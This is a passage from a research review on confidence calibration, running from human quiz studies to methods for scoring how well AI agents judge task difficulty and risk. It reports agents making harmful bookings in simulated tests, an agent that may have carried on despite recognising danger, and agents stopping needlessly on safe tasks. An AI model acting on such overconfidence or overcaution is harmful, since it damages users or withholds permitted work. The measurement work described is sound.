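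Juslin and colleagues answered this with a review of 130 sets of results from two-choice quizzes. In 35 of them, the researchers had defined a set of things, such as all the countries in the world, and drawn questions from it at random. Mean confidence was 73% both in these and in the other 95, but the success rate was 72% with random questions and 64% with the others. Overconfidence was therefore 1 percentage point in the first group and 9 in the second.

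They then compared only hard quizzes, matching the ordinary and random ones so that people got about 65% right on each. Overconfidence was 10 points on the ordinary quizzes and 5 on the random ones. So the way questions are chosen affects overconfidence even when difficulty is the same, but some overconfidence remains on hard questions chosen at random. Juslin and colleagues don't count this as proof of a bias. They say one could use the same reasoning to prove that people are naturally underconfident by giving them only easy questions. They found no study with random questions in which people got more than 75% right and were still significantly overconfident.

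They also identify two ways measurement can create a hard–easy effect. One is the confidence scale, which in these quizzes runs from 50% to 100%, so a group that gets everything right can't be overconfident and a group that gets half right can't be underconfident. If people make random errors in reporting their confidence, errors at the ends of the scale can only go inwards, which lowers reported confidence on the easiest questions and raises it on the hardest.

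The other comes from using the success rate twice, once to decide which quizzes were hard and again to calculate overconfidence. Suppose four groups each have a true success rate of 75% and a mean confidence of 75%. By luck, two score 80% and two score 70%. The groups that scored 80% look 5 points underconfident, and those that scored 70% look 5 points overconfident. Researchers can avoid this by measuring difficulty on half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half.

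Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in 17 sets of results from their own laboratory, all with random questions. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in the success rate. Correcting for either problem alone reduced this to about 4 points, and correcting for both reduced it to 2. With both corrections, people would be overconfident by 3 points on a quiz where they got half the answers right, and underconfident by 6 points on one where they got everything right.

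This is a much smaller effect, but the estimate is rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 0.7, so the data are compatible with no effect. Juslin and colleagues advise caution because errors in the two corrections could add up. The corrections also leave out the kind of regression in the worked example, which doesn't come from measurement error. Neither adding more tasks nor fixing the difficulty in advance, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did in 1980, would remove the calibrated agent's 13 points.

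Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, notes that the estimates of random error in reporting probably include some real biases. If so, correcting for that error may also remove part of what psychologists were looking for. Merkle's main argument, though, is that nobody can learn from the hard–easy effect how good someone's judgment is, because almost everyone will display it. The proof uses the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises:

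covariance of success and overconfidence = covariance of success and confidence − variance of success

A negative result is a hard–easy effect. The result is always negative if confidence varies less from test to test than the success rate does. In the worked example, the calibrated agent's mean confidence differs by 14 points between easy and hard tasks, while its success rate differs by 40 points.

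Merkle then considers people whose private estimates are perfectly calibrated but who make random errors in reporting them. They take several tests that differ in difficulty only by chance. If their private probabilities are spread evenly over the scale, they will show the effect whenever the variance of their errors is below 0.167. Estimates of this variance from real experiments are between 0.015 and 0.03. The effect disappears only on tests where people are certain of nearly every answer. Someone who fills in confidence ratings without reading the questions will also show the effect, so it can't be used to tell good judges from bad ones.

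The effect sometimes reverses, which seems to be a problem for Merkle. Gigerenzer and colleagues point to a 1987 study by David Ronis and Frank Yates, in which people were more overconfident about general-knowledge questions than about upcoming basketball games, although the games were harder to get right. Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory predicts this, since nobody can select games for their surprising results before they are played. Merkle replies that two tests are too few to establish a trend, and that two results can show the reverse of the usual pattern even when the larger set they come from follows it.

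These results don't show that people's confidence is reliable. Juslin and colleagues' conclusions concern two-choice quizzes, and they accept that people are more overconfident when giving a range for an unknown number. Even on two-choice questions, good averages can hide errors. When Juslin and colleagues compared whole quizzes by mean confidence instead of success rate, people resembled the calibrated agent in that their overconfidence showed no reliable trend and, with random questions, stayed around zero.

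Within a quiz, the students looked more like the face-value agent. On Gigerenzer and colleagues' first set of random city questions, where average overconfidence was almost exactly zero, students were right on 90.8% of the answers they gave with 100% confidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest memory failures as a cause, while Juslin and colleagues' account points to random errors in reporting. Either way, someone who checked only the answers the students were unsure of would have missed the errors in about one in eleven of the students' certain answers.

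## How misjudged difficulty is measured

To show that an agent misjudges difficulty, a researcher needs the agent's judgment, the task's actual difficulty, and a score that compares the two. Researchers have several options for each, and their choices can make a correct judgment look wrong or hide a real error.

### Obtaining the agent's judgment

The simplest method is to ask a model how likely it is to solve a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models this about each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model attempted the tasks in separate prompts, so that the attempts couldn't influence its estimates.

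A researcher can compare a stated probability directly with a success rate, but a model can produce a number without having assessed the task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) asked a small model to state its confidence at every step of simulated household chores. When the model always chose its most likely output, it stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. Sometimes a model gives no number, which Hathidara counts as 50%. In a simulated shopping test, only 8% of the untrained model's replies contained a readable number, so most of its recorded confidence values were this default.

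Asking a model to rate the difficulty of tasks, say from 1 to 10, shows whether it ranks them correctly. The ratings don't show whether the model is overconfident, because a 7 doesn't correspond to any particular failure rate. The model may also be rating how hard the task would be for a person.

A third option is to read confidence from the model's own calculations. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for each one. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) takes the average over an answer of L tokens:

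average log-probability = (1/L) × sum of log(probability of each token)

A model's confidence can be estimated from its token probabilities without asking it an extra question. In Hathidara's tests, a related measure of how evenly the untrained model spread probability across possible tokens predicted success better than its stated confidence did. But token probabilities depend on wording, so if a correct answer can be phrased in ten ways, each phrasing may get a low probability. A command that deletes the wrong volume can also have high token probabilities.

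Researchers can also infer an agent's judgment of difficulty from its actions, such as declining a task, checking a file or asking the user. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of contracts that paid $1 for solving a programming task and cost $1 for failing. A model maximising expected profit would accept whenever its estimated chance of success was above 50%. A loss-averse model might decline at 60%, so a refusal alone doesn't reveal the model's estimate. The researchers therefore also collected stated probabilities and found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given them, which is some evidence that the stated probabilities reflect whatever guides the decisions.

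Behaviour is harder to interpret in ordinary work. An agent that runs the tests after every edit may be following a habit from training, in which case running them is not evidence of how risky it thought a particular edit was.

When the researcher asks also matters, because an agent may estimate its chances well before the work and badly during or after it.

Estimates made before attempting a task are difficult to get from reasoning models, because these models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. A model asked only how likely it is to solve a short programming task can write the whole program in its hidden reasoning and base its estimate on the result. Barkan and colleagues prevented this by setting the budget for hidden reasoning to zero, but their results therefore describe reasoning models without the reasoning they would normally use.

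Longer tasks largely avoid the problem, because a model can't repair a large program without opening its files. Barkan and colleagues used 499 software repair tasks and let some models reason. They asked the model for a new estimate after every tool call, up to 70 calls, and again after it submitted its work.

The wording of the question matters during a run. Hathidara argues for asking "Will this run succeed?" rather than "Is this step correct?", because a long task usually has many valid routes, so there may be no single correct next step.

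Asking an agent whether to proceed can also change the behaviour under study. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) copied runs at the last page before a booking and asked the agent in one copy whether the booking should go ahead. The agents that were asked made the harmful booking 5 to 12 percentage points less often than those that were not.

### Fixing the actual difficulty

The most direct way to find a task's actual difficulty is to run the agent on it and count failures. One run per task is enough to estimate the average failure rate over a thousand tasks, but it gives almost no information about any single task. Estimating one task's failure rate to within about 10 percentage points takes around 100 runs if the rate is near 50%.

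Human ratings of difficulty, or the time a person needs for the task, take less work to use if someone has already collected them. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) object to such measures in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* because tasks that are hard for people can be easy for models, and the reverse. They also object to using another model to judge difficulty, since it has its own biases. Human ratings are more useful for finding out whether a task looks easy to the person delegating it.

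The experimenter can also set the difficulty. Prims and Moore did this by changing how close a guess of someone's weight had to be to count as correct. Michael and colleagues did something similar with guesses of a person's age at death, for which official life tables give the best achievable success rate. Few of the tasks people give agents have a quantity that an experimenter can adjust this easily.

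Measuring difficulty by counting failures can produce a false hard–easy effect if the researcher uses the same runs to sort the tasks and to score the agent's confidence. Juslin and colleagues identified this problem in quizzes. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks and states 70% every time, so it judges their difficulty correctly. A researcher runs each task five times and calls it easy if at least four runs succeed. About 528 tasks meet this standard by luck. Their success rate in those runs is 86%, so the agent looks 16 points underconfident on them. The other 472 have a success rate of 52%, so the agent looks 18 points overconfident on them, even though all 1,000 tasks are equally hard.

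The remedy is to run every task five more times and use only the new runs for scoring. Both groups then succeed about 70% of the time, and the effect disappears. This method suits agents better than people because a model can repeat a task with no memory of the first attempt.

New runs remove only the part of the effect that comes from luck, so the calibrated agent in the earlier example would still show its 13 points. New runs also don't help when every run shares a fault, such as a broken test that rejects correct work.

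### Scoring confidence

Expected calibration error prevents most of the cancelling that can hide errors in average overconfidence. The researcher sorts the N tasks into bins by stated confidence, for example 70–80%, and compares confidence with success inside each bin:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (tasks in bin / N) × |success rate in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

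Brier score = average of (c − y)²

For both measures, lower is better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, and higher is better. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of a success and a failure

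A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every success received higher confidence than every failure.

The two agents from the first example each succeeded at six of ten tasks. One estimated an 80% chance of success on every task. The other estimated 90% on five tasks, where it succeeded four times, and 70% on the other five, where it succeeded twice. The table shows their scores before and after a researcher subtracts 20 points from every estimate.

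| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 70% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 60% on every task (corrected) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 70% or 50% (corrected) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

Pairing each of the six successes with each of the four failures gives 24 pairs. The success has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the failure has higher confidence in 2, and the two are tied in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Subtracting 20 points from every estimate doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same.

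After the correction, the agent that always states 60% has a perfect expected calibration error. The agent that states 70% or 50% has a worse calibration error but a better Brier score, because the Brier score also rewards telling tasks apart. If the true chance of success is p, the expected Brier score for stating c is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, so an agent does best by reporting its true chance of success. The first term remains even then, and falls only if the agent learns more about which tasks it will succeed at.

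A low Brier score can be misleading when success is rare, because an agent that always states the overall success rate p scores p(1 − p), which is then small. In one of Hathidara's tests, only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful runs. An agent that stated a 5.7% chance of success at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054 and an expected calibration error near zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Hathidara therefore uses AUROC and the success rate among the most confident steps to judge whether an agent can tell successes from failures.

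Expected calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. If a researcher put the 70% and 50% estimates in the table into one wide bin, the error would fall from 0.10 to zero. Michael and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and an extra one for answers given with exactly 100% confidence, where an error may be especially harmful. Small samples raise the measured error because success rates vary by chance. An agent that states 70% on ten tasks, and does have a 70% chance of succeeding at each, will on average show an error of about 0.11.

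### Task difficulty, position in the run and foresight

An agent can have a high AUROC without being able to tell which attempts at a given task will fail. Suppose it succeeds on nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard task, and always states 90% confidence on the easy task and 10% on the hard one. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90, even though its confidence within each task is the same for successes and failures. That confidence helps in deciding which task to accept, but not when to interrupt a run.

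Hathidara's agents state their confidence at every step, and each step counts as a success or failure according to how the whole run ends. An agent can be more confident at a step in a successful run than at one in a failed run for three reasons: the task is easier, the attempt is going better, or the steps come at different points in their runs. Hathidara separates these reasons with four versions of AUROC that apply the same formula to different pairs of steps.

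- **Pooled AUROC** compares every step of every successful run with every step of every failed run, so all three reasons can contribute.
- **Between-task AUROC** first replaces each step's confidence with the average for its task. Comparisons within a task become ties, and only differences between tasks count.
- **Within-task AUROC** compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages over tasks. Task difficulty can't contribute.
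- **Depth-matched within-task AUROC** compares attempts at the same task only at the same step number. This leaves foresight about the particular attempt.

As a baseline, Hathidara also scores a rule that ignores the agent and gives earlier steps higher confidence. The table shows results for an untrained agent, based on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, on 128 household tasks.

| AUROC | Agent, first three steps | Agent, all steps | Step-counting rule, all steps |
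|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Between-task | 0.825 | 0.884 | – |
| Within-task | 0.606 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Depth-matched | – | 0.633 | 0.500 |

Over whole runs, the step count predicted success better than the agent's confidence did. Failed runs tend to be longer, so reaching a late step is a sign of failure regardless of the agent's confidence. Over the first three steps, the step count did no better than chance, with a pooled AUROC of 0.499, while the agent's confidence scored 0.689, which must come from something other than run length. Most of it seems to come from recognising which tasks are easier, since the between-task figure is much higher than the within-task one.

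The within-task figures are also less certain, because only 20 of the 128 tasks had both successful and failed attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the first three steps runs from 0.515 to 0.696. Separating these figures from comparisons between tasks matters for judging remedies too, because Hathidara's training mainly improved how the agent ranked tasks in this environment.

The most relevant figure for misjudged difficulty is the between-task AUROC at the first step, when the agent has seen only the task. The depth-matched figure is the relevant one for stopping a run that has started to go wrong.

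### Hazardous tasks and safe twins

Harm is rare enough that even 1,000 actions may include none, so researchers can't easily score an agent's stated probabilities of harm the way they score its stated probabilities of success. Instead, they build simulated tasks in which the obvious action would do harm, and record whether the agent takes it.

An agent would get a perfect score on these tasks if it refused everything or was too incompetent to reach the harmful step. To rule out both, researchers add a safe twin, a copy of the task with one fact changed so that the same action does no harm. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, a coworker asks the agent to book a spa session for a pregnant client whose record advises against water above 38 °C. The session is in a hot tub at 40 °C, or 32 °C in the safe twin. An agent that understood the risk should book the session only in the safe twin. Zhou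 and colleagues read the outcome from the booking site's log, so they don't need a second model to judge what happened.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks, and in each pair the agent should act on one task and stop on the other. A pair counts as correct only if the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the task and acts at random with probability q gets a pair right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. Many of the pairs involve missing or contradictory information, so the test covers more than risk.

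The percentages from the two halves of such a test can be hard to compare across agents. Suppose agent A stops on 60% of hazardous tasks and 5% of their safe twins, while agent B stops on 95% and 60%. B does far less harm, since it completes only 5% of the hazardous tasks compared with A's 40%, but it also abandons most of the harmless work. To find out which agent is better at telling hazardous tasks from safe ones, researchers use d′ ("d prime"), a measure from signal detection theory.

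The theory assumes that each task gives the agent some impression of danger, which can be pictured as a number. Safe tasks produce a bell curve of impressions, and hazardous tasks produce another with the same spread but a higher average. The agent stops when its impression exceeds a threshold. The distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′:

d′ = z(stop rate on hazardous tasks) − z(stop rate on safe tasks)

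Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(5%) is −1.64. For A, d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9, and for B it is 1.64 − 0.25, or about 1.4. A is therefore better at telling hazardous tasks from safe ones, and B does less harm only because it stops more readily. If the assumptions hold, A could lower its threshold until it also stopped on 95% of hazardous tasks, and it would then stop on only 40% of safe ones.

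A user choosing between A and B as they are would also need to know how common hazards are. If one task in a thousand is hazardous, then over 100,000 tasks B causes 5 harms and A causes 40, but B stops needlessly about 55,000 more times than A. B is the better choice only if one harm is worse than about 1,570 needless stops.

The same theory gives a measure of where the threshold lies, called the criterion:

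criterion = −½ × (z(stop rate on hazardous tasks) + z(stop rate on safe tasks))

It is 0.70 for A, which leans towards acting, and −0.95 for B, which leans towards stopping. The signs are reversed if acting rather than stopping counts as the response, as in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

Real models differ in this way too. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both since superseded, had similar d′ values of 1.78 and 1.73 but criteria of 0.47 and 0.01. GPT-5.5 was about as good at telling the tasks apart but more likely to act. When the researchers added a strict instruction to check every request before acting, Opus 4.7 stopped on 93% of the tasks where it should have, up from 79%, but also on 41% of the tasks where it shouldn't have, up from 19%, so its d′ barely changed. The same instruction raised d′ for two models that had stopped too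 rarely, from 1.49 to 1.90 and from 1.32 to 1.80.

Two models can have nearly the same accuracy but make opposite errors. Dong and colleagues describe two small models that scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a tool. One rarely called it even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

The criterion is harder to compare across tests because it is relative to the tasks in each test. Suppose an agent stops whenever a task seems at least 1.5 standard deviations more dangerous than the average safe task. If the hazards in a test average 2 standard deviations above the safe tasks, the agent's criterion is 0.5 and it seems reckless. If the hazards are more obvious and average 4, its criterion is −0.5 and it seems timid, though its threshold hasn't moved. Dong and colleagues address this problem by asking about physical situations,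 such as using a humidifier in a dry room or a damp one, and computing how much the action helps with a fixed rule.

They also reverse some questions, so that answering "no" means going ahead. For four of 16 models, the apparent caution was mostly a tendency to answer "no" whichever way the question was worded.

Perfect scores cause a problem because z(100%) is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a standard correction that adds half a case to the count and one to the total. An agent that stops on 20 hazardous tasks out of 20 then has a rate of 20.5/21 and a z of 1.98. If it stops on 200 out of 200, its z is 2.81. The scores of two excellent agents may therefore differ partly because they were tested on different numbers of tasks.

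Paired tasks can also detect needless caution. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a fact to one version of a task that makes a precaution unnecessary, such as a note that lost data can be regenerated, and measures how much less often agents take the precaution. Both versions are needed because an agent that never takes precautions would seem to have excellent judgment if it were tested only on the version with the added fact.

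An agent that takes the harmful action may have misjudged the risk, but it may also never have opened the page with the relevant fact, or it may have recognised the danger and carried on, as the PocketOS agent may have done. To distinguish these cases, Zhou and colleagues check the log to see which pages the agent opened, and separately ask the same model whether the action on those pages should go ahead. If the agent opened the pages and made the booking, but the model answers "stop" when asked separately, a better estimate of the risk might not have prevented the harm.

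## How language models judge the difficulty of questions

Most of the evidence on how models judge difficulty comes from quiz questions rather than agents' runs, because each question has a known answer and a wrong answer does no harm. Some researchers sort the questions by how often models fail at them, and others by how hard the models rate them. Only sorting by the models' ratings shows what happens on tasks that look easy to them.

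### Questions sorted by actual difficulty

Michael and colleagues gave eleven models six sets of questions and asked them to state the probability that each answer was right. Across all the sets, mean confidence was 88% and the success rate was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

That average hides large differences between the sets. The table shows four of them, with each figure averaged over the eleven models. (The SAT is an entrance exam for American colleges, and the LSAT is one for law schools.)

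| Question set | Success rate | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT reading passages | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |

The models were most overconfident on the hardest of these sets and underconfident on the two easiest, as people are. They were also more confident about the true-or-false trivia than about the SAT passages, although they got fewer of the trivia questions right. Some of this may come from the format, since the models gave a single number for a true-or-false answer but had to divide 100% among four options on the SAT.

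The LSAT row combines two groups of models. Four models solved at least 95% of the 86 puzzles, with a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven solved 37% on average, with a mean confidence of 78%. The puzzles were much harder for the second group, but its confidence was only 16 points lower.

These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. To change only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues wrote a set called LifeEval. Each question gives the sex of an American and an age that the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables then give the true probability:

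true probability = sum, over every age within the margin, of the chance that this person dies at that age

A guess at a man's age at death is nearly certain to be right to within 20 years if he has already reached 80, but very likely to be wrong if he is 25 and the guess must be within one year. The life tables also determine how hard each question is, so luck can't put a question in the wrong group.

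Between the one-year and 20-year margins, the models' mean confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability of success rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. These increases of 46 and 82 points give a sensitivity of 0.56 on Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's measure.

This is better evidence of a real error than most hard–easy effects. The calibrated agent in the earlier example showed the effect through regression to the mean, because some hard tasks looked easy to it. LifeEval states the margin in the question, so an agent can tell hard questions from easy ones. An agent that had learned how often one-year guesses succeed would state about 10% confidence in them.

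The models were too cautious on plainly easy questions, but the error that matters most for routine-looking actions is overconfidence. LifeEval has no questions that look easy but aren't, so it can't show how models handle them.

### Reasoning models and newer models

Michael and colleagues classed five of their models as reasoning models and six as chat models. On LifeEval, the two groups made almost equally good guesses but differed greatly in their confidence.

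| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The fourth row is the slope of a line that predicts overconfidence from difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80% and barely changed between the hardest questions and the easiest.

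Reasoning may not explain all of the reasoning models' advantage, since they also tended to be newer and larger. The labels "reasoning" and "chat" are also rough. Gemini 2.5 Flash was classed as a chat model but had a slope of 0.19 and solved nearly all the LSAT puzzles, while the two Claude Sonnet models were classed as reasoning models but solved fewer than half of them.

Some models had probably also memorised the life tables. A judge model found specific figures from the tables in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. But it found almost none in the answers from the two Claude Sonnets, whose slopes were still only 0.18 and 0.33, so memorisation can't explain the whole difference between the groups.

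Other results on reasoning are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores for GPT-5 of 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. Lower scores are better, so GPT-5 improved from low to standard effort but not from standard to high. Part of the gain may come from more accurate answers, since the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which longer reasoning made models more overconfident, because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high.

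Newer models aren't reliably better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst score despite being one of Google's newest models at the time. The best models were underconfident on questions that nobody could know the answer to. They stated 25% confidence, the lowest value on the scale, but their guesses were right considerably more often than that.

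Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, 13 of which they later excluded after an audit. On the remaining 87, the model's mean stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it resolved nine (10.3%). Resolving nine open conjectures is impressive, but the model forecast its success poorly. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, while stating 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093. The researchers chose only open problems, so the 51-point gap cannot be used to estimate the model's confidence on ordinary work.

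### Are models less sensitive to difficulty than people?

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared models with the participants in Moore and Healy's quizzes. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The models showed the hard–easy effect, but their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did.

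When asked only for an answer and a confidence level, Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, got 90% of the high-school biology questions right, with a calibration error of about 2 points. It got 29% of the expert physics questions right, with an error of 56 points. If all of that error was overconfidence, its mean confidence on the physics questions was about 85%, only a few points lower than on the biology questions.

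The comparison with people is loose, because Xu and colleagues couldn't obtain the original quiz questions. Moore and Healy's hard quizzes were also much harder for the people who took them than the expert questions were for the models. On LifeEval, by contrast, models had a sensitivity of 0.56, higher than the 0.37 that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in untrained people. Neither study of models gave people and models the same questions, so it's unclear whether people or models respond more to difficulty.

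School levels are also a poor measure of difficulty for a model. GPT-4o got 95% of the high-school biology questions right and 96% of the college ones. So Xu and colleagues also plotted confidence against the models' success rates, which sorts the subjects by actual difficulty.

Another reason to distrust a model's stated confidence is that it can depend on the role given in the prompt as well as on the question. In tests, a model stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layman, but its accuracy hardly changed.

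### Ratings of effort and ability

Confidence may not be the best thing to ask a model for. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models work through 38 tasks, from coding to recognising emotions. They divided the tasks into a standard group and a hard group, with the hard tasks taken from tests that current models still struggle with. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10, including its confidence, the effort the task took, its own ability, and how pleasant the task was.

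For most models, ratings of effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did. Each model's best rating beat confidence by an average of 0.07 to 0.10 AUROC, depending on the type of model and the group of tasks. The researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results, so luck probably accounts for some of the gain. But effort came out ahead too consistently for luck to explain all of it, and it still predicted failure after they controlled for text length and outside ratings of task difficulty.

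Bhattacharyya and colleagues also conclude that effort is better calibrated than confidence, but this depends on how they converted the effort ratings into chances of success. Their confidence results are easier to interpret. The gap between confidence and success was smaller in larger models on the standard tasks but stayed large on the hard ones. This compares tasks by their actual difficulty, or at least by how difficult the tests are for models in general.

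Effort was most useful for predicting failure on tasks that need reasoning. On tasks that mainly need recall of a fact, confidence and ability predicted failure better, presumably because recalling a wrong fact takes no more work than recalling a right one. This could matter for agents, because an agent that is wrong about which environment a command affects has made an error of fact and might still rate the command as effortless.

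The researchers then let six models decline questions from the hard group. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it got 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer right, rising to 35.2% if the prompt told it to consider its confidence first and 39.4% if the prompt told it to consider the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.2% at best, although its difficulty ratings helped predict which questions it would fail, so a model can evidently judge difficulty usefully without acting on that judgment.

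### Questions that models rate as easy

Unlike these experiments, *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) grouped questions by how easy they looked to the model. It tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer. Each problem also had an altered version with an added passage that looked relevant but did not change the correct answer or the method of solution. The passage typically added 37 words to a 226-word problem.

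Each model answered both versions five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one. Across about 45,000 scored answers, the passage lowered the success rate by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The success rate fell by 11.4 points for models that reason by default and by 13.9 points for models without a reasoning mode, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

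In separate prompts, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. Akimitsu sorted the model-problem pairs into four groups of roughly similar size by the model's rating of the original version. The fifth column of the table shows the loss divided by the original success rate.

| Model's rating | Success, original | Success, passage added | Loss in points | Loss as share of right answers | Pairs never solved in original |
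|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 26% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 21% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 17% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 16% | 42.3% |

Even without the passage, the ratings were useful only for identifying the hardest problems. Within the half that the models rated easiest, the ratings did not predict success. The models were no more likely to solve a problem rated 2 than one rated 6, and they got a third of the easiest-rated problems wrong. An agent that used such ratings to decide which easy-looking tasks to check would do about as well by choosing at random.

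(The grouping itself may blur the picture a little. Models use the scale differently, so a weak model that rates everything 3 puts many of its failures in the easiest group.)

The passage lowered scores most on the problems the models rated easiest, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 points in the hardest group. However, scores in the hardest group had less room to fall, because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse on it. In ten attempts at the original version, models never solved 42% of the pairs in the hardest group, compared with 14% in the easiest.

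Akimitsu tested this by removing those pairs. In the full data, each extra point of rated difficulty reduced the loss by 1.8 percentage points. This figure fell to 1.35 without the pairs that models never solved, 1.25 without those solved less than 20% of the time, and 0.9, half the original, without those solved less than half the time. Only the full-data figure is statistically significant at the 5% level. The pattern looks similar when the loss is measured as a share of right answers, with the easiest group losing 26% of them and the hardest 16%.

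The removal also exaggerates the loss among the pairs that remain, because the same attempts are used to choose the pairs and to measure the loss. Juslin and colleagues identified this problem in quizzes. The reported averages imply that models solved about 5% of the altered versions of problems that they had never solved in the original, so some of the pairs counted as "never solved" only because of bad luck.

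The models rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier than the originals, although they solved fewer of them. This is weak evidence that the altered problems looked easier, because a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the passage had no effect on ratings (p = 0.071). The title's "more confident" also overstates the result, because no model stated a probability of being right. But the difficulty ratings should have risen if they tracked the models' chances of solving the problems, and there is no sign that they rose.

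Researchers can also sort questions by perceived difficulty using a model's confidence, since the questions it is surest about are the ones that look easiest to it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, does this for recent models. With clean evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with confidence of 90% or more. Its mean confidence on these was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. With buried evidence, it gave 118 such answers, with a mean confidence of 98.4%, and 81.4% were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

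GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore about 16 points overconfident on questions that looked easy to it. But almost every question looked easy to it. Only five of its answers in the buried setting had confidence below 90%, and one of those was right. The overconfidence seems to come more from a general tendency to state 98% confidence than from a special weakness on easy-looking questions.

### Difficulty signals inside models

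A model could have better information about difficulty than its ratings suggest. As it processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can test whether these contain a measure of difficulty. They fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, to questions whose difficulty they know:

predicted difficulty = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at the end of the question, before the model starts its answer. The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b, then test the formula on questions they left out of the fitting.

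*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) fitted probes to 60 models. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how hard human contestants had found a set of mathematics problems, and 0.81 for a set of programming problems. On school arithmetic problems, where the difficulty scores came from the failures of language models other than the one under study, the best correlation was only 0.58. The difference could partly reflect the problems themselves.

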